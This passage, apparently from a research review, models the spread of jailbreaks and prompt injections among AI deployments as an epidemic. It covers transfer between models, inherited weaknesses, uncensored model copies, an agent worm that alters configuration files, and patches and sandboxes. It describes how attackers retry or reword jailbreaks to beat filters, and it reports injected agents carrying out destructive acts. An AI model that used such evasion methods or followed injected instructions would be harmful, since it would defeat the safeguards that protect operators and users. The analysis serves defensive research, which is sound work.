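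The texts of jailbreaks might also help distinguish broadcast from contagion. People often edit a jailbreak before they repost it, and later copies inherit the edits. Researchers could use these edits to draw a family tree, as geneticists do with mutations in a virus. A tree in which nearly every version derives directly from one original would point to broadcast, while one with many generations would point to contagion. Shen and colleagues' collection has the texts and dates, but unedited copies would be impossible to place in the tree.

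AI companies could use their logs to test whether people become more likely to use a jailbreak as more of their contacts do. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) sets up a similar test for AI agents that post on the site MoltBook. It relates the time until an agent first uses a phrase to the number of times the agent has already been exposed to that phrase. The method treats the earliest post containing a phrase as the origin of all the others. Phrases can be as short as two words, so agents that came up with one independently would count as having picked it up from others. A study of jailbreaks would need to match much longer pieces of text. It would also have to allow for people with similar interests reading the same websites, because they would adopt the same jailbreaks at about the same time without influencing each other.

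The closure of a large website would be a natural experiment. In the invented example with an R0 of 0.5, removing the outside source would cut the share of users holding the jailbreak from 24% to 12% in about 12 weeks, and the share would keep falling towards zero. With an R0 of 2, the share would fall only from 57% to 50% and stay there. JailbreakChat stopped adding jailbreaks after May 2023 and has since closed, but other websites were growing at the time. A fair test would have to follow the same jailbreaks on all of them.

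## How shared model weights change susceptibility

A jailbreak works only on susceptible deployments, however people get it. The epidemic equations treat susceptible hosts as independent of one another, which is doubtful when many deployments run copies of the same few models.

### Copies of one model

Suppose a jailbreak has a 40% chance of working on a given deployment. If deployments respond independently, the chance that ten in a row resist it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If all ten are copies that always respond alike, the chance is 60%. The average success rate is the same in both cases, but the outbreaks would differ. With five contacts per infectious period, R0 is 2 when deployments respond independently. When they respond alike, R0 is 5 for jailbreaks that work and zero for those that don't.

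Real deployments fall between these extremes. Operators add filters and system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. Models also choose their words partly at random, so an input that fails once may work the next time. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how alike copies remain, using wrong answers to factual questions rather than jailbreaks. Across four small open models, the errors of separate runs had a correlation of 0.68 when the runs used the same model and 0.40 when they used different ones. The number of independent hosts that N copies are worth is then

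N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and even a million are worth only about 1.5. If jailbreaks behave like these errors, a company that tests a new jailbreak on 100 deployments of one model learns little more than it would from testing two.

Instructing ten copies of a model to take different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, cut the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, nearly as far as mixing two models did. Raising the randomness of the output from a low setting to a normal one cut it from 0.85 to 0.54. But randomness gives little protection against an attacker who can retry, since a jailbreak that works on 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten. The experiment did not include filters, which probably account for more of the difference between deployments than role instructions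 do.

### Transfer between different models

A jailbreak made for one model transfers if it also works on another. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found that jailbreaks computed on small open models often worked on commercial chatbots too, although far more often on some than on others. If jailbreaks normally transferred this way, the number of different models in use would hardly affect their spread.

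Later tests have found less transfer. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2023 approach with two small models from the Llama 2 family as the source, then tried the resulting jailbreaks on fine-tuned versions of eight open models. (Fine-tuning trains an existing model further to adapt it to a task.) On versions of Llama 2 7B, one of the source models, 40% of the jailbreaks worked, compared with between 0.6% and 22% on versions of the other seven models. The lowest figure was for Llama 2 13B, a larger model from the same family, so jailbreaks don't always transfer well within a family. Few of the online attacks that Gasmi and colleagues tested transferred either.

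Whether a jailbreak that works on one model will transfer to another is partly predictable. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak attempts on each of 20 open models, ten times each, and compared all 380 pairings of a source model with a target. A jailbreak that got a harmful answer from the source nearly every time was more likely to transfer than one that worked occasionally. Transfer also depended on how similarly the two models represent text internally, which the researchers measured by checking whether the same harmless prompts were close to one another in both models' representations. A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good guide to its success on the other when the two were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar. This result concerns how jailbreaks rank by strength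 rather than how often they succeed, so it can hold for a pair of models even if far fewer jailbreaks work on one than on the other.

Similar internal representations seem to be a cause of jailbreak transfer. When Angell and colleagues trained three models to imitate another model's answers to harmless requests, the internal representations became more alike and jailbreaks transferred better. Developers commonly train new models on text that older models wrote, so models may share weaknesses even if nobody copies any weights.

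A plausible explanation is that whether a model refuses a request depends on its internal representation of that request. Models with similar representations then tend to make errors on the same requests, while differences in size, training data and safety training make their errors diverge. A jailbreak that barely works on one model probably depends on quirks that other models don't share.

Attacks can also transfer mostly in one direction, from more robust models to weaker ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that beat the most robust models worked on others 44–81% of the time, but attacks that beat vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones. In a mixed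 population of agents, an injection written for a weak model would therefore mostly stay among weak models, while one that beat the strongest could reach most of the population. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability, so upgrading to a more capable model is not necessarily a defence.

Models from different companies also make many of the same factual mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o,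 Claude and Gemini.

These correlations are weaker evidence about jailbreaks than they look. Companies train their models on much of the same internet text, which would explain shared factual mistakes, but each company does its own safety training. In the injection competition, 17 times as many attempts succeeded against the most vulnerable model as against the most robust. The link with accuracy is more worrying because, if it extends to safety, today's differences between companies could shrink as their models improve.

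### Weaknesses inherited from a base model

Anderson and May's theory also covered vertical transmission, from parent to offspring. Fine-tuned models start from a parent model's weights, so they can inherit a weakness without any contact between deployments.

Tan and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks transfer from a parent model to its fine-tuned descendants, using eight open models with five fine-tuned versions of each. With an established attack method, jailbreaks computed on the parent worked in 9–40% of attempts against its descendants, compared with 30–70% for jailbreaks computed directly on the descendants. Depending on the model, the parent's jailbreaks were therefore between about a third and a little over half as effective. They also worked better than jailbreaks computed on unrelated models.

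A stronger method raised the jailbreak success rate on descendants to 63–89%. Compressing a fine-tuned model to run on cheaper hardware changed this rate by six percentage points at most. Further training on human preferences, a common form of safety training, lowered it by 5 to 13 percentage points. Descent mattered less with this method, because jailbreaks from an unrelated parent worked more than 60% of the time in many cases. All the models were small and fine-tuned for ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. Fewer weaknesses might carry over when a company does a lot of its own safety training.

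Vertical transmission is an imperfect comparison because a fine-tuned model inherits susceptibility, not the infection itself. This is more like inheriting a gene that makes a person vulnerable to a disease than catching the disease from one's mother.

The more descendants a model has, the further an inherited weakness could spread. Most public records of descent are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg analysed 1.86 million models there in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). Some models had very many direct descendants, while other families spanned many generations. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen were direct descendants, and only two of those had descendants of their own.

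If a family has one ancestor and every later model has exactly one parent, the average number of children per model is just below one (146/147 for Granite), because each model except the first is counted as a child once. This average can't be used as a reproduction number, because it is the same whether the family has stopped growing or is about to grow rapidly.

Laufer and colleagues also found that two models with the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. This suggests that developers change models quickly and in similar ways, but the comparison used descriptions such as licence, language and task rather than behaviour, so it doesn't show that siblings share weaknesses. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026), which draws on 3.02 million recorded links, emphasises how a few early ancestors influence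 what their descendants can do. A weakness in one of those ancestors could affect a similarly wide range of descendants.

According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only about 7% of Hugging Face downloads are of models that have gone through two or more rounds of derivation. A developer who finds a weakness cannot easily trace everything that inherited it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that the same vulnerable models persist in code, software packages, derived models and finished applications, and that the paths between these can be seen only by combining several unconnected data sources. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to recover missing links, but its test families contained only seven to nine models each.

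### Models with refusals removed

When someone removes a model's refusals, most models derived from it inherit the compliance itself rather than just a vulnerability to jailbreaks, so this is true vertical transmission.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. The count relied on an AI classifier without a human check. Other users had repackaged these models into 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. After a tool automated the removal of refusals in November 2025, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

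Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average, but this figure is not an R0, because the copies mostly don't lead to further copies. The people who repackage models take them straight from the original producers. Only 24% of producers also repackaged models, and three accounts made 52% of all the copies. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each.

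Downloads resemble contagion even less. Someone who downloads a model from a public hub gets it from the hub, not from an earlier downloader, and may never pass it on. In the epidemic model with an outside source, this means that ε is large and β is close to zero. The applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub fit this description. Of 1,643 applications that used or recommended a model without refusals, 30% used the same model family, mainly because a popular download service offered it by default. New applications also multiplied when such services became easier to use, several months before the surge in new models.

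Download counts are also hard to interpret because they can include ordinary models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total, but about 20 million of those were for Mistral-7B, a base model that people download for all sorts of purposes. The study's count of new models, which rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, is more informative.

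Because a few accounts make most of the copies, acting against them would reduce supply much more than acting against individual producers, but it would not remove files that people already have. One of the three largest accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but according to 10a Labs, copies of its models persist elsewhere. In the equations, removing such accounts lowers the rate of new infections but leaves the recovery rate at zero.

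### Traits that spread best between related models

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", a kind of transmission that seemed to require a shared base model. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers often came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had no visible connection to them. This happened only when the teacher and student came from the same base model.

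*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that a teacher model's preference shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes which numbers it writes. Training on those numbers pushes the student model in the same direction. Part of that direction is specific to one model, so the same numbers have less effect on a model with different internals.

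Later work has qualified the original rule without overturning it. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests on very small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students came to favour the animal more than any comparison student did. When the two started with different weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% still did. Among the students that exceeded every comparison student, the typical gain was 35 percentage points in the first case and only 0.8 in the second.

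*Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same pattern with a useful skill, counting letters. Student models trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved from about 27% to 59.8% accuracy when they shared the teacher's base model. A student with a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a comparison student, although it could learn the task well from direct training.

Whether a trait spreads between models with shared weights also depends on how the receiving model is trained. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a student model started from the same base as a cat-loving teacher. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time when training could adjust the weights only in a very restricted way, and 3% of the time when training could change every weight freely. An epidemic model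 that gave every copy of a model the same susceptibility would leave out this difference.

All of these students had to train on the teacher's output, which deployed models don't ordinarily do. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether a similar bias can pass between agents that only read each other's messages. They gave the first of six agents a hidden cue associated with an animal, and each agent then wrote to the next. In the lion test, the first agent named the lion about 20 times as often as it did after conversations with random cues, the second six times as often and the sixth about twice as often. For the sixth agent, the difference was statistically clear for only three of the ten animals, even with the strongest cues.

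The effect on truthfulness was small. Cues associated with false answers lowered the first agent's accuracy by about one percentage point and the third agent's by 0.4 points, compared with cues associated with true answers. A bias that fades at every step is unlikely to cause an epidemic unless many agents can receive messages directly from the source.

Weckbecker and colleagues expect the association between cue and bias to be specific to each model, so an agent running on a different model might repeat the cue without picking up the bias. They didn't test this, because all the agents in each experiment ran the same model. If they are right, mixing models would limit the harm but not necessarily the spread.

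### An outbreak across three models

In a hypothetical example, three models run 50%, 30% and 20% of all agent deployments, and deployments can infect one another with a prompt injection. The injection works equally well on all three models, every infected deployment contacts others at random, and R0 is 4, so the herd-immunity threshold is 75%. A developer can make all deployments of its own model immune in one step.

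| Models fixed | Share of deployments immune | Effective reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.0 |
| Third only | 20% | 3.2 |
| First only | 50% | 2.0 |
| Second and third | 50% | 2.0 |
| First and third | 70% | 1.2 |
| First and second | 80% | 0.8 |

Fixing the first model halves the reproduction number, but the outbreak stops only when the second is fixed too. No other pair is enough, so the developers of the two largest models must both act. A vaccination campaign can approach the threshold one person at a time, but in this population large blocks become immune at once.

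The 0.8 in the last row assumes random contact. If users of the third model mostly meet each other, perhaps because they work in the same industry, their deployments will too. Suppose that 60% of the contacts of third-model deployments are with others on the same model. After the first two fixes, each infected deployment still infects 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 others, so the outbreak continues within the third model, which the average immune share of 80% would not show. The outbreak would continue at any same-model share above 25%, only slightly more than the 20% expected from random contact.

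### Is one dominant model more dangerous?

In the early 2000s, security researchers warned that the dominance of Microsoft Windows had created a monoculture, in which one flaw exposed most of the world's computers at once. The same argument applies to AI models. If an injection works on only one model, then under random contact each case infects R0 times that model's share of deployments. The injection can therefore spread only if the share is larger than 1/R0, which is 25% when R0 is 4. An injection that works only on the first model in the example can spread (4 × 0.5 = 2), while one that works only on the third can't (4 × 0.2 = 0.8). If ten models each had a 10% share, an injection with the same R0 that worked on only one of them couldn't spread.

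Transfer between models quickly weakens this protection. If the injection also worked 20% as well on the other nine models, the reproduction number would be 4 × (0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or about 1.1, and the outbreak could grow again. A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues also suggests that a mix of models can be less diverse than it appears. If 20 firms each interviewed a quarter of applicants and chose independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none.

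Shared inputs can have the same effect as shared weights. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a stock market with 400 trading agents that behaved as real models had in their tests. A single fake headline crashed the market in every run, because all the agents sold everything within one decision cycle. They were all reacting to the same headline, not infecting one another. All three models tested reacted in the same way, so using a mixture of them instead of one would probably not have helped.

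Defenders of a dominant model can reply that it is also the easiest to fix. In the example, one developer can make half of all deployments immune with a single change. With ten equal models, eight developers would have to fix theirs before the immune share passed 75%, and some might take months. Monoculture makes a large outbreak more likely but may also make it shorter. Which effect is larger depends on whether the fix holds and arrives in time. The simulated market crashed before anyone could have changed a model, but automatic halts and hard limits on losses, which are controls outside the models, could prevent the crash.

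The reply also assumes that the developer still controls the deployments, as it does when the model runs on its own servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that with open weights, the developer can neither detect nor revoke a harmful modification, and a safety test of the original model does not cover models derived from it. If the dominant model in the example had open weights, a new version would protect only the deployments whose operators chose to install it. If operators installed it on half of those deployments, 25% of all deployments would be immune, and the reproduction number would fall from 4 to 3 instead of to 2.

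## Whether patches can produce herd immunity

A patch here means any change that makes a jailbreak or prompt injection fail, such as further training, a filter or new standing instructions. The developer of a hosted model can patch every copy at once, but a patch stops a jailbreak permanently only if it keeps working and nobody finds a way around it. The epidemic formula makes the equivalent assumptions that immunity lasts and the parasite doesn't change.

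### Protecting one host or protecting the herd

A patch directly protects a deployment if it makes the jailbreak fail there. Herd immunity is the protection that an unpatched deployment gets because patches elsewhere have stopped the jailbreak from spreading.

*Global control of COVID-19* recounts a 1923 experiment that separates immunization's protection of those who receive it from its protection of others. Topley and Wilson exposed cages of mice to a bacterium. About 97% of the mice died in cages where none were immunized, and 33% died in cages where all were. In cages where a third were immunized, 57% died, compared with the roughly 76% expected if immunization had helped only the mice that received it.

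Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011) report in *Herd Immunity* that after certain vaccines against pneumococcal and *Haemophilus* infections were introduced, between one third and two thirds of the fall in disease in some populations occurred among people too old to have received them. Those vaccines stop people from carrying the bacteria as well as from falling ill. A vaccine that prevented illness but had no effect on infection or infectiousness would produce no herd immunity.

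The equivalent evidence for AI would be a fall in successful attacks on unpatched systems after others received a patch. The experiments described below can't provide it, because they either protect every system or test systems one at a time.

Patching some ordinary chatbots could even increase jailbreak attempts on the rest, if users who fail on a patched chatbot move to an unpatched one. Herd immunity is more plausible for agents, because an agent that resists a prompt injection also doesn't pass it on.

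### Patches that work most of the time

The threshold 1 − 1/R0 assumes that immunity is complete. If a vaccine blocks only a fraction E of transmission, Fine and colleagues give the share of the population that must receive it as

V_c = (1 − 1/R0)/E

With an R0 of 4 and a vaccine efficacy (E) of 0.9, the share of people who must be vaccinated to stop the infection is 0.75/0.9, or 83%. With an E of 0.7, it is 107%, which is impossible, so the infection would continue even if everyone had the vaccine.

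| R0 | E = 1 | E = 0.9 | E = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 4 | 75% | 83% | Impossible |
| 10 | 90% | 100% | Impossible |

Even if every host has the patch, each case causes R0(1 − E) new ones, which is below one only if the patch cuts transmission by a factor larger than R0. To stop an infection with an R0 of 4, for example, a patch must cut transmission by more than 75%.

*Herd Immunity Under Individual Variation and Reinfection* (Montalbán, Corder and Gomes, 2020) reaches the same limit for partial immunity after recovery. In its model, recovered hosts keep a fraction σ of their original susceptibility. If σ is below 1/R0, the infection dies out and some hosts never catch it, but if σ is above 1/R0, the infection persists and every host eventually catches it repeatedly.

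They also show that it matters how a population becomes immune. Vaccinating a random 1 − 1/R0 of hosts is enough even if some are much more susceptible than others, but infection reaches the most susceptible hosts first and can produce herd immunity at a lower share. For one common pattern of variation, that share is

1 − R0^(−1/(1 + ν²))

where ν is the standard deviation of susceptibility divided by its mean. With an R0 of 4 and a ν of 1, it is 50% instead of 75%. Operators who patch only after an attack could benefit from this effect, because their patches would go to the most susceptible deployments first, but only after those deployments had been through the infection.

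Measuring a patch's effectiveness, E, on single attempts overestimates it if attackers can retry. If a filter blocks each attempt with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, it blocks ten in a row only 35% of the time. Against users willing to try ten times, E is 0.35, far too low to produce herd immunity when R0 is 4. Retrying helps less if the filter always blocks text it has blocked before, because the attacker then has to rewrite the jailbreak.

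### A patch against rewritten jailbreaks

Shen and colleagues measured how a real patch affected jailbreaks that people were sharing in 2023. They tested jailbreaks from the 11 largest groups in their collection on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 0.69 on the March version, 0.67 on the June version and 0.10 on the November version. The November update reduced the success rate of 71% of these jailbreaks to below 0.1.

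The update seems to have taught the system to recognize the jailbreaks rather than the harmful requests. The November version refused to add one and one when the question came with a jailbreak that no longer worked. When the researchers asked the test questions plainly, it answered 42% of them, since the set included milder topics such as legal and financial advice. It answered fewer when they added a typical jailbreak.

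But some jailbreaks could still get past the patch. When Shen and colleagues changed only 10% of the words, the success rate of the most effective jailbreaks rose from 0.477 to 0.857. Most jailbreaks improved much less, and the average rose only from 0.103 to 0.279, still below the rate for plain questions. Three jailbreaks from smaller groups worked more than 80% of the time on the November version without any rewriting.

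The most effective jailbreaks matter more for spread than the average one. Suppose that a jailbreak has an R0 of 4 and that its spread is proportional to its success rate. The update cut the average success rate about 6.5-fold, enough to stop a typical jailbreak. It cut the highest rate only 2.1-fold, or 1.2-fold after rewriting. The patch would therefore have stopped most jailbreaks but left the most effective ones spreading.

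On average, fewer than ten rewrites of a jailbreak were enough to beat the original's success rate, and the most effective jailbreaks needed four or fewer. A useful mutation in a virus arises by chance, whereas a person can produce ten variants in an afternoon and share only the one that works.

### Detectors that go out of date

A separate detector is easier to update than the model it protects. Piet and colleagues trained one on a month of data from early 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. If every jailbreak it caught failed, the reduction in transmission would have fallen from 500-fold to 18-fold. An 18-fold reduction would still bring an R0 of 4 below 1, but not the values above 20 that some projections give for agent worms.

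Retraining largely solved the problem. Each week, the detector labelled the new messages itself and the researchers retrained it on those labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged detector, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages. Retraining on human labels worked no better.

This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to label the next week's jailbreaks correctly. When the detector started with only a week of human-labelled data and was retrained monthly, it did hardly better than one that was never retrained.

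The slow change is partly due to the data, in which about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were repeated draws from only 76 texts, combined with different harmful requests. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. On two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the training data, the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attempts. A second system, which tested whether a suspicious input would also unlock other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. It was less accurate on familiar jailbreaks, so the two systems work best together.

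The imperfect-vaccine formula can also show how quickly a developer has to replace a patch that stops working. With an R0 of 4 and an E of 0.9, 83% of deployments need a working patch. If patches fail at different times on different deployments, operators must replace each failed patch within an average of one fifth of the time it lasted. If patches last 50 days, operators have an average of 10 days to replace each one after it fails.

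If a rewritten jailbreak defeats the patch everywhere at once, as it could on a hosted model, the 83% becomes the minimum share of time the patch must work for the infection to dwindle in the long run. This threshold holds only while cases are rare, because a jailbreak that spreads quickly could reach most of its potential users during a single long period when the patch isn't working.

### Faster patches and harder targets

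Developers can shorten these gaps by learning from the first few successful attacks. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this in *Rapid Response* (2024) on three models with six types of jailbreak. They took one successful example of each type, used a language model to generate about a thousand similar ones, and trained an input filter on the results. The best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same types more than 240-fold. It cut the success rate of altered versions that the filter had not been trained on more than 15-fold.

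By the test above, this defence could stop a known jailbreak with an R0 of up to 240, or an altered one with an R0 of up to 15. That compares well with the 1.2-fold reduction left after people rewrote the best jailbreaks in 2023. But Peng and colleagues prepared the altered versions in advance, while real attackers could keep adjusting theirs until one got through. The method also requires the company to notice a successful jailbreak soon after someone uses it. A private group that uses its jailbreak sparingly might give the company no example to learn from.

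More recent work has made jailbreaks harder to find. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company offered rewards to testers who could find a single jailbreak that got the model to answer eight target questions. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it drew answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give, and universal if it did so for all eight.

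| Filter | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Reads each answer together with the question | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The production version withstood an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic originally described, so the extra security did not come from refusing more harmless requests.

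The improvement is probably real, but the last row is weak evidence for it. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average, and there would be one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The zero for the two-stage version is also misleading, because experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

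These rates can't serve as E in the vaccine formula because they measure how hard it is to invent a new jailbreak, while E measures how well a patch blocks one that is already circulating. Even if an expert needs 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, everyone else can copy it in a few seconds. In the model with an outside source, the filters reduce ε, the rate at which new jailbreaks arrive, and rapid response shortens how long each one works.

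Evading a filter can also make a jailbreak less useful, much as drug resistance can slow a bacterium's growth. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect for two attacks of the kind that had beaten the previous filters. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, 49% under one attack and 32% under the other. People have less reason to share a jailbreak that makes the model's answers worse. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that other attacks could evade the filter with a smaller loss of accuracy.

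### Defences against an agent worm

*AgentWorm* measured how far common defences reduce transmission between agents by adding security instructions that OpenClaw users had published to the agents' instruction files. The mildest version advised general caution. A stronger one told agents to treat outside content as information rather than instructions, and the strongest also told them never to change their own configuration at an outsider's request. The table shows the share of trials in which the worm completed its full cycle.

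| Route | No defence | General caution | Outside content is not instructions | Protect the configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Marketplace add-ons | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Direct messages | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| All routes | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

(The apparent setback for add-ons in the third column may be chance, since each figure for a route with a defence comes from 60 trials.)

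The strongest instructions reduced success only 1.8-fold. If each agent has five contacts per cycle, as the paper assumes, an infected agent would still cause 5 × 0.37 = 1.85 new cases per cycle, down from 3.25. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, that adds up to 37 new cases over a whole infection (R0 = 37).

The instructions were weak because they relied on the model's judgement, which the worm was manipulating. Once the worm was in the configuration file, the model read it alongside the security rules and gave both the same authority.

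Limits on which commands an agent may run reduced the success rate of the worm's harmful task from 0.71 to zero, but the share of agents that passed the worm on fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. The limits are like the vaccine Fine and colleagues describe that prevents illness without preventing transmission, so they would protect the operators who used them and almost nobody else. They might even help the worm spread, because an infected agent that does no visible damage is harder to notice. If operators took 9% longer to clean such agents, the reduction in R0 would disappear.

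Sandboxing, which confines an agent's actions to a temporary environment, stopped the worm completely. The worm could no longer alter the real configuration file, so its changes disappeared when the session ended. In the vaccine formula, the efficacy E is therefore one for this worm, although a flaw in the sandbox would lower it. At the paper's calculated R0 of 21 to 32, 95–97% of agents would need a sandbox if operators chose which agents to protect at random. Protecting the agents with the most contacts first could lower that share.

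Coverage appears to be close to zero. The experimenters examined 82 readable public OpenClaw configuration files, and none turned on the sandbox. 62% required a login, which restricts who can reach the agent but doesn't stop the worm from arriving through a conversation the agent already accepts. Only 14 files came from active deployments, so the sample is small and may not be typical of the total population of more than 40,000 agents.

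Security settings also take up operators' time. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands before switching to a weaker setting. The paper recommends that OpenClaw turn the sandbox on by default, which would probably raise coverage far more than better advice would.

### When resistant agents stop cooperating

A population of agents could resist every prompt injection by ignoring all messages, but it would get no work done. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They sent one agent a malicious instruction and recorded whether the group eventually took an action that would destroy the laboratory. In separate tests, they measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless instructions.

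The study compared written warnings with "vaccines", which gave agents false memories of having safely handled an unrelated malicious message. Each defence had a passive form, which taught agents to refuse malicious messages, and an active form, which also taught them to warn other agents.

| Defence | Runs without the destructive act | Harmless instructions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
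| Passive warning | 87% | 52% |
| Active warning | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

On average, the vaccines made the group safer without measurably reducing cooperation, whereas the written warnings made agents suspicious of each other. Results varied widely between models. With the active warning, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o prevented the destructive act in every run, but it accepted only 17% of harmless instructions, down from 92%. GPT-3.5 became less safe with either warning.

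All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. Measuring cooperation as well as safety is still useful, because on safety alone the warnings would have scored about as well as the best vaccine. But accepting odd requests is a rough measure of cooperation, and Peigné and colleagues suggest measuring how well the group completes its work instead.

They also found that agents rarely passed on exact copies of the malicious instruction. Most reworded it, so it changed as it spread even though nobody was trying to evade a defence. A filter that recognizes only the original text could therefore miss later versions.

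### Defences that spread

In the active version of the vaccine, an agent that recognizes an attack can protect others by warning them, so the defence spreads through the same contacts as the infection. Cowpox, a defence proposed in 2025 for agents that read both images and text, distributes a "cure" sample that protects clean agents before they meet the attack and also helps infected ones recover. It is named after the mild disease that Edward Jenner used to protect people against smallpox.

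A simple model shows why such a cure could be powerful. In an invented example, a worm has an R0 of 4, and a cure spreads through the same random contacts. Cured agents can't catch the worm until the cure wears off, which on average takes as long as recovering from the worm without the cure. Let R_c be the cure's reproduction number when there is no worm.

If the cure works only on clean agents, it eventually reduces the worm's effective reproduction number to R0/R_c, where R_c is the cure's own reproduction number. To stop a worm with an R0 of 4, the cure must then spread better than the worm, with an R_c above 4. If the cure also works on infected agents, the worm's effective number falls to R0/R_c², because the cure shortens infections as well as leaving fewer agents susceptible. An R_c above 2 is then enough. Because the cure spreads on its own, nobody has to find the infected agents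 or manually patch a target share of the population.

A defence of this kind is risky because it needs agents to accept and forward messages that change their behaviour, which is also what a worm needs. An attacker could imitate a warning or alter a cure. The live oral polio vaccine poses a similar problem, since it can spread from vaccinated children to their contacts and protect them, but occasionally regains the ability to cause disease. An operator could reduce the risk by letting agents accept cures only from a verified source, although the cures would then spread less freely.

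### Copies that nobody can recall

A patch for a hosted model needs no help to spread, because the developer can change or withdraw the model centrally. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the US government ordered restrictions on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release on June 9, 2026. Anthropic later restored access worldwide and published details of the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity uses.

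Hosting a model does not guarantee that every user gets a patch. OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 in dated versions, so a program that kept using the June 2023 version did not get the November update. But OpenAI could eventually retire the old version.

A patch for a model with open weights reaches only the copies whose operators install it, and the developer can't recall the rest. With an R0 of 4 and a patch that blocks 90% of transmission, herd immunity is impossible if more than 17% of deployments remain unpatched. If the unpatched copies mostly interact with one another, an outbreak could continue among them even when they make up a smaller share of deployments.

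Old copies of models could also keep a jailbreak in circulation after hosted models have blocked it, just as wild animals can maintain a disease that vaccination has eliminated in people. Attackers could use these copies to develop new variants without a company monitoring them. The limited transfer of jailbreaks between models reduces this threat to hosted systems but doesn't protect people who run the old copies.

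Many agents combine a hosted model with software on the operator's own machine. A single update to the model can make every such agent better at recognizing a worm, but the model's developer can't turn on a sandbox or remove a worm from the agent's configuration file. The operator has to do those things on each machine.

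## Whether unsafe behaviour passes from agent to agent

In the epidemic equations, a patch lowers the chance that a contact passes on the infection, and nothing else changes that chance. It stays the same from the first contact to the tenth, however many other hosts are infected. This assumption is reasonable for a virus but doubtful for agents, which can read what other agents are doing and decide whether to join in.

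### Simple and complex contagion

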